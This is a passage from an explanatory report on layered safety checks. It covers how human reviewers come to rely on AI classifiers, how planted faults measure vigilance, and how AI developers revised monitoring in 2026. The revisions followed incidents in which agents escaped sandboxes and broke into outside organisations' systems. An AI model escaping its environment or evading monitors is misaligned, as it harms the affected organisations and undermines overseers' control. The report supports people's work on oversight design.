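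To estimate dependence, the tester needs faults that fool the classifier. Suppose that 300 planted faults go through both layers, the classifier misses 30 of them, and the reviewer misses 10 of those 30. If her overall in-place miss rate is 0.2, Yang and Park's formula gives

a = (10 − 30 × 0.2) / (30 × 0.8) = 0.17

which is close to THERP's moderate level. But 10 out of 30 is such a small sample that the true value could be anywhere from 0 to about 0.4. It would be more efficient to collect changes that are already known to fool the classifier and plant only those. The reviewer's miss rate on them then goes straight into the joint calculation. The planner must not raise that figure again for the presence effect, because the test took place with the classifier running and already includes it.

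Introducing a new layer in stages helps separate its effect from everything else that changes at the same time. The company switches on the classifier for a few teams at a time, in random order, and plants faults in every team's queue throughout. Suppose the miss rate rises from 10 to 22 per cent in teams that have the classifier, and from 10 to 13 per cent in teams still waiting for it. The best estimate of the presence effect is then the difference between the two rises, 9 percentage points. If waiting teams think the classifier already covers them, the comparison will understate the effect.

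Time spent per review is easy to record, but the circuit-board experiment showed that it is a poor substitute for a miss rate. A sudden halving of review times is a good reason to plant more faults, but steady times do not justify ceasing to plant them.

Exposure is harder to estimate because a company has few products and launches each of them once. It can record how many people use a model and what the model is allowed to do, but it also needs to know what it would have released without the new layer. The best time to find out is before anyone builds the layer. Managers could write a release plan for the next year that assumes the layer won't exist, and later compare the plan with what they did. Some of the difference may have other causes, such as a competitor's launch.

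Where measurement is impossible, the planner has to ask experts. In the 1980s, the NRC tested two techniques for turning expert judgement into human error probabilities with uncertainty bounds. Experts on AI review should probably answer separately before any discussion, since a group can leave the hard thinking to one member. They should also be asked concrete questions, because "Of ten bad changes that the classifier has passed, how many would your team approve on a Friday afternoon?" is easier to answer than a question about degrees of dependence.

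Expert estimates will have wide uncertainty ranges. According to the NRC's 2005 guide, the upper bound on a human error probability is typically 10 to 100 times the lower bound. Even a factor of 10, centred on the engineer's assumed miss rate of 0.2, gives a range from 0.06 to 0.63.

### Reporting a result when data are missing

A planner who knows both layers' in-place miss rates but nothing about their dependence can still set limits on the joint miss rate. Two layers can't both miss more often than the better one misses, so with in-place rates of 0.1 and 0.2, the joint rate is between 0 and 0.1. The engineer's miss rate was 0.1 before the classifier was added, so without evidence on dependence, the planner can't rule out that the classifier has not reduced risk at all, even if exposure stays the same. An honest report would give this range and explain why the planner expects a figure near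 0.03.

Many risk analysts use simulation to calculate a range of results. They draw a value for each uncertain input, work out the result and repeat this thousands of times. Drawing each input separately assumes that a company with careless reviewers is no more likely than any other to expand recklessly. Hurried managers could easily cause both, so the simulation should draw bad values together more often than separate draws would. Otherwise it will make the worst outcomes look too rare.

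When nobody can estimate a number well, EPRI suggests finding the value at which the decision would change and asking whether that value is plausible. In the worked example, with the other inputs unchanged, the classifier stops reducing harm if exposure grows more than 3.2 times, if the engineer's overall miss rate passes 42 per cent, or if *a* passes 0.375. Managers can argue about those thresholds without agreeing on a best estimate. With exposure doubled, the classifier helps as long as the engineer catches at least half of the dangerous changes the classifier misses. Skitka's students, who missed 41 per cent of the events their aid failed to announce, would have met that threshold, though not by much. A company that can make only one measurement should plant changes known to fool the classifier and count how many its engineers approve.

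## Trials of measures that keep checks independent

A company that plants faults and finds that its engineers approve most of them can choose among several remedies. Researchers have tested one in a large randomised trial at a working company. The evidence for most of the others comes from laboratory experiments or long use, and AI developers published few results with the measures they announced in August 2026.

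### Naming one reviewer

At Meta, an engineer who wants to change the company's code needs at least one colleague to accept the change. She can ask a particular person or a whole team. Asking a team is convenient when she doesn't know who understands the code best, but each member may assume that somebody else will review it. Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, tested a remedy on 12,500 engineers, split evenly into two groups. When an engineer in the test group asked only a team, Meta's software also named one person, chosen at random from the three it ranked as the best reviewers for that change.

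Naming a person to review each change cut the time that changes spent waiting for review or under review by 11.6 per cent. Reviewers spent no less time looking at each change, so they seem to have started sooner rather than rushed. Changes that already had a named reviewer took no longer than before, although one engineer had worried that people would neglect their other reviews. Meta then adopted the measure for every change sent only to a team.

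The named reviewers were also among the best qualified, which might have made them faster. An earlier Meta trial on 82,000 changes makes this less likely, because a better ranking of reviewers did not significantly change review time.

Rigby and colleagues measured delay, not how many defects reviewers caught. As the circuit-board experiment showed, steady viewing times are weak evidence of careful reading. The trial therefore better supports naming an owner for an urgent alert, where the danger is that nobody opens it, than naming one to make a review more thorough. Meta kept the rest of the team on the request, so a colleague could still step in if the named person was away.

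A company that always recommends its best expert as the reviewer will overload that person. In another trial, on 28,000 engineers, Meta tried to prevent this by moving busy reviewers down the list of recommendations. The researchers ran the new software on old reviews and predicted that the top-ranked reviewer's workload would fall by 73 per cent. In the live trial it fell by 18 per cent, because engineers skipped people who had time but didn't know the code. A planner who uses old records to estimate the benefit of a new safety layer may also overestimate it by assuming that people will behave as they did before.

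### Holding people to account

A named reviewer can still skim. In Cymek's simulated plant, loafing disappeared when participants expected feedback on their own performance, which suggests that people check more carefully when they will have to answer for the result. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that students with an automated aid made fewer errors caused by relying on it when they had to answer for their accuracy or their overall performance.

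*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a simulated combat task in which 52 students identified targets with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, but this difference disappeared among students the researchers held accountable, who may have learned to distrust bad advice.

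Professionals responded less to being made accountable. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots on simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed, and found that making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may make pilots careful, or careful pilots may just be more likely to describe themselves as accountable. Pilots also already know that they are accountable for their flights. An experienced engineer probably feels the same about her reviews, so a memo reminding her that she is responsible may achieve little, whereas showing her which bad changes she approved would give her new information.

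Accountability can also make people escalate cases to protect themselves. Suppose the checker with the suspicion scores from the earlier model sees 100,000 cases, of which 1,000 are bad. If she treats a miss as being as bad as 100 false alarms, as the company does, her best threshold is about 1.0, and she misses 157 bad cases and raises 15,800 false alarms. Now suppose her manager punishes every miss and ignores false alarms, and she comes to treat a miss as being as bad as 1,000 false alarms. Her best threshold falls to about −0.2, and she misses only 16 bad cases but raises about 55,600 false alarms. The company considers the 141 extra bad cases she catches equivalent to about 14,000 false alarms, but she raises nearly 40,000 more false alarms to catch them. Judging her on both kinds of error would remove much of the incentive to escalate too many cases.

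### Planting faults to keep people alert

Airport screeners will almost certainly never see a real bomb, so many airports use threat image projection, in which the X-ray machine inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a passenger's bag. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) explain in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* that the screener gets a message when she has caught or missed one of these images. At many airports, European rules require screeners who catch too few to take extra training and pass a test before they go back to work.

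Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that screeners at one European airport caught 88 per cent of the fake threats projected into X-ray images of bags. This gives the airport an estimate of a human layer's miss rate during normal work, which AI developers seldom have. But it doesn't show that the projected images made screeners more vigilant, because the airport had no comparable group working without them.

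Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, ran laboratory experiments in which students searched for a letter T among Ls. Only one display in ten contained a T. In one part of the session, the researchers added displays with a planted T and showed the students afterwards where it was. Students then found more of the real Ts, and their false alarms remained rare. They also took about 8 per cent longer over displays that contained no T.

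In a later experiment, 32 students searched larger displays for two different letters while a camera tracked their eyes. Planting targets raised the share of real targets they found from 68.0 to 75.6 per cent, which cut their misses by about a quarter. The students looked first at items that resembled the letter the researchers had planted most often, but they didn't examine significantly more of each display. A further experiment suggested that planted targets help mainly by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone does not explain the benefit.

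People may get better at finding only the kinds of fault that testers plant. When Becker and colleagues planted only one of two letters, students found more of that letter but no more of the other. They did not become significantly worse at finding the other letter, which suggests that planting one kind of fault does not distract people from the rest. Similarly, if testers always plant stolen passwords in code changes, engineers may become good at spotting passwords but remain just as likely to miss a disguised back door.

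The number of planted targets is also a problem. In the part of the eye-tracking experiment that used them, a quarter of the displays were plants. To match that, a team that reviews 1,000 real changes a week would have to write, track and remove more than 300 false ones. These experiments don't show whether one plant in a hundred would keep reviewers alert. A company that can plant only a few should use them to measure vigilance and not expect them to improve it.

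Some simpler measures have failed. Becker and colleagues list experiments in which researchers showed people which areas they hadn't looked at, made them wait before answering, or split each display into two halves. People still missed a larger share of the targets when targets were rare. Filming people improved their searching overall but did not remove that problem either. A rule that engineers must keep each change open for at least five minutes may do no better.

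Staff can also learn to recognise the test. In a study of 600 projected images from the same airport, 51 professional screeners judged that 24 per cent contained visible errors, such as a weapon that passed through the heel of a shoe. They thought that 26 per cent showed something no attacker would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. In all, 34 per cent had at least one of these flaws. The share was 65 per cent for images of loose items in a tray and 8 per cent for images of bags.

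Riz à Porta and colleagues argue that projection still works because two-thirds of the images look realistic. But the flaws in the other third could inflate the hit rate. If screeners caught every flawed image because of its flaws, their overall hit rate of 88 per cent would mean that they caught only 82 per cent of the realistic images and missed 18 per cent, rather than 12. Screeners might also start looking for badly inserted pictures instead of weapons.

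In software testing, too, reviewers may recognize a planted change because it comes from an unfamiliar account or because nobody has discussed it in the team's chat. Testers could ask reviewers afterwards which changes they thought were planted, and report the miss rate separately for planted changes that nobody suspected.

### Giving the task back for a while

Briefly handing an automated task back to people can reduce automation complacency without the need to plant faults. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had people in a simulated cockpit watch an automatic engine monitor while doing two other jobs. Participants detected few of the monitor's failures during the first 40 minutes. Some then did the engine task themselves for ten minutes, and they detected significantly more failures after the automation resumed.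 This also worked when the researchers handed the task back only to people who had been monitoring poorly.

The experiment lasted only three half-hour sessions, so it can't show how often an engineer would need such a break over a year. Taking over a task can also be dangerous if the person does it worse than the machine. In code review, a company could avoid that danger by picking a random tenth of changes and running the classifier on them only after the engineer has decided. She would have to review those changes without its help, but it could still block anything she missed. She would also spend some time reading changes that the classifier could have stopped earlier.

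### Hiding the earlier verdict

There is little direct evidence that hiding the first check's result from the second checker keeps the two checks independent, though it is perhaps the most obvious way to try. Cymek's letter searches don't show that it helps, because pairs of inspectors did at least as well as independent checks would be expected to, whether or not the second inspector could see the first one's marks.

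Medical evidence is not much firmer. People searching images miss more targets when targets are rare. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which having two people search the same images reduced these extra misses and another in which it didn't. Zhao and colleagues report that there are few randomised trials of double-checking medication, and that researchers often record whether a second nurse signed but not whether the nurse checked independently.

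Four of the 14 reviewed studies tested ways of getting nurses to follow the double-checking rule, including written reminders, teaching combined with feedback, and barcode systems that record each check. Several of these methods improved compliance, although the evaluations were limited and inconsistent. But nurses can follow the rule almost perfectly while hardly ever checking independently, so a barcode system that records a second nurse's presence might improve recorded compliance without making the checks more independent. A system that required the second nurse to enter her own calculated dose before it displayed her colleague's would record an independent calculation.

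Hiding a monitor's verdict can also remove useful information. An investigator who doesn't know why the monitor flagged an agent may search the wrong part of a long transcript. She could record her own judgement before seeing the monitor's, which would keep that judgement independent and still let her use the monitor's evidence. The company would have to keep both judgements, because she might change hers to agree with the monitor.

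Hiding a classifier's verdict from an engineer prevents her from missing a change because the classifier approved it. But she still knows the classifier exists, and may read everything less carefully as a result. Hiding verdicts therefore addresses failure dependence better than it addresses the presence effect.

### What AI developers changed in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both announced changes in August 2026 after their agents broke into real organisations' systems. Several of these changes resemble the remedies above, and others replace human judgement with a fixed rule or an automatic response.

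Anthropic built a classifier to detect when a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic uses it in its own cyber evaluations. It uses a similar classifier in riskier training environments, and adapted that one so that training would not reward the model for evading it.

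Anthropic has also asked each outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to have somebody verify, before every evaluation, that the sandbox is sealed. It wants testers to have the model itself try to break out before a run, under close supervision and with no internet connection. It also asks them to confirm that the task is possible, since agents with impossible tasks tend to look for other routes, and to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims about the environment that may turn out to be false.

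These rules make it clearer who has to check, but Anthropic does not say in its announcement how it will confirm that outside testers keep their commitments. If its staff are less careful because a partner has promised to test the sandbox, the promise could recreate the problem it was meant to solve.

OpenAI set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect worrying behaviour. It also has a rule that teams should pause an activity when they can't quickly show that a top-priority alert is false. The company promised to define who may stop an activity and who may approve restarting it, and was working on a system that would automatically end an evaluation if nobody answered the alert.

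An automatic stop removes the worst outcome of the volunteer's dilemma. If every engineer waits for someone else to answer an alert, the test run stops, and the company loses that run instead of letting an agent escape. Staff may then answer fewer alerts, but each unanswered alert does less damage.

| Remedy | Position in August 2026 | Results published at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifier that stops escape attempts | In use | No miss rate or false-alarm rate |
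| Anthropic's sandbox checks and rules for outside testers | Adopted internally; outside testers asked to commit | None on whether they prevent escapes |
| Anthropic's tighter criteria for dismissing flags on training tasks | Under way | None |
| OpenAI's wider monitoring of agents' written reasoning | Partly in use and expanding | Would have raised an alert over a day before the Hugging Face break-in |
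| OpenAI's automatic stop when nobody answers | In development | None |
| OpenAI's clearer authority to pause and restart work | Promised | None |

Anthropic searched the transcripts of its recent internal evaluations. In those that used its own sandbox tools, it found no case of a model breaking out to reach outside systems. That is reassuring about those evaluations, but it can't show how well the new classifier works.

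OpenAI also tested a cheaper safeguard, the standing instructions and software that surround its public coding agent. In preliminary experiments, these could cut a model's tendency to attack systems outside the test to less than 1 per cent of its usual level. The experiments did not test whether staff would respond better to an alert. OpenAI also designed the test after the incident, and the reduction might be smaller on a different kind of task.

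A new monitor may make the people behind it worse at checking, as Skitka's automated aid did. Skitka found that students with the aid thought the task was as difficult as students without it did, and reported trying just as hard. They also did no better at the joystick task, so they had not obviously shifted their attention to other useful work. An on-call engineer who starts to treat the absence of alerts as proof that nothing is wrong might likewise feel as diligent as before.

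Companies can test whether staff still notice trouble by themselves. OpenAI plans to add tripwires and automatic probes that regularly check whether its controls work. Some of these probes could imitate an escape that the monitor cannot see, with no warning to staff. The company would need to tell the probes apart from real incidents quickly, so that a test did not distract responders from an attack.

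### The price of more checking

Extra checks take time from other work. Double-checks in the hospital Westbrook studied took 107 hours per 1,000 doses, and Anthropic's security drive in 2026 led its product teams to pause most new features. These delays are easy to accept just after an incident but harder to defend after a year without one, when managers can see the delays but not the accidents the checks prevented.

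Alarm fatigue is harder to predict. Suppose 20 top-priority alerts arrive each week, 19 are false, and staff can't clear about half of the false ones within 30 minutes. Under OpenAI's rule, they would pause nine or ten harmless activities a week. The researchers running those activities would soon ask for a narrower definition of "top priority". The deadline applies only after an alert gets that label, so the threshold for assigning it could still rise. Similarly, if tighter rules for dismissing flags leave reviewers unable to clear the queue, engineers may tune the monitor to raise fewer flags. A company should therefore track how many alerts it places in each category, as well as how quickly staff respond to them.

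Sometimes a company would do better to remove a weak check. Suppose an engineer who tests her own changes misses 10 per cent of dangerous faults when nobody reviews her work. When she knows that a colleague will review it, she tests less and misses 14 per cent. The review then has to stop more than 29 per cent of the faults that reach it just to restore the original level of safety:

0.14 × 0.71 = 0.10

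If the reviewer misses 80 per cent of them, 11.2 per cent get through, and removing the review would make the code slightly safer and save his time. If he misses 60 per cent, 8.4 per cent get through and the review helps, but the company should ask whether his time would prevent more harm elsewhere.

Removing a check is risky when nobody has measured these rates. Swiss nurses reported feeling more accountable after their hospital abolished double-checking, but an engineer may feel more responsible without catching more faults. Zhao and colleagues recommend concentrating independent checks on higher-risk situations, which suggests that it would be safer to start by removing them from low-risk changes. A company could drop the second review for a random half of these changes, tell the engineers which ones, and plant the same kinds of fault in both halves. If the half without the review lets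 through no more faults than the other, the company can move the reviewers to the changes that could do the most damage.
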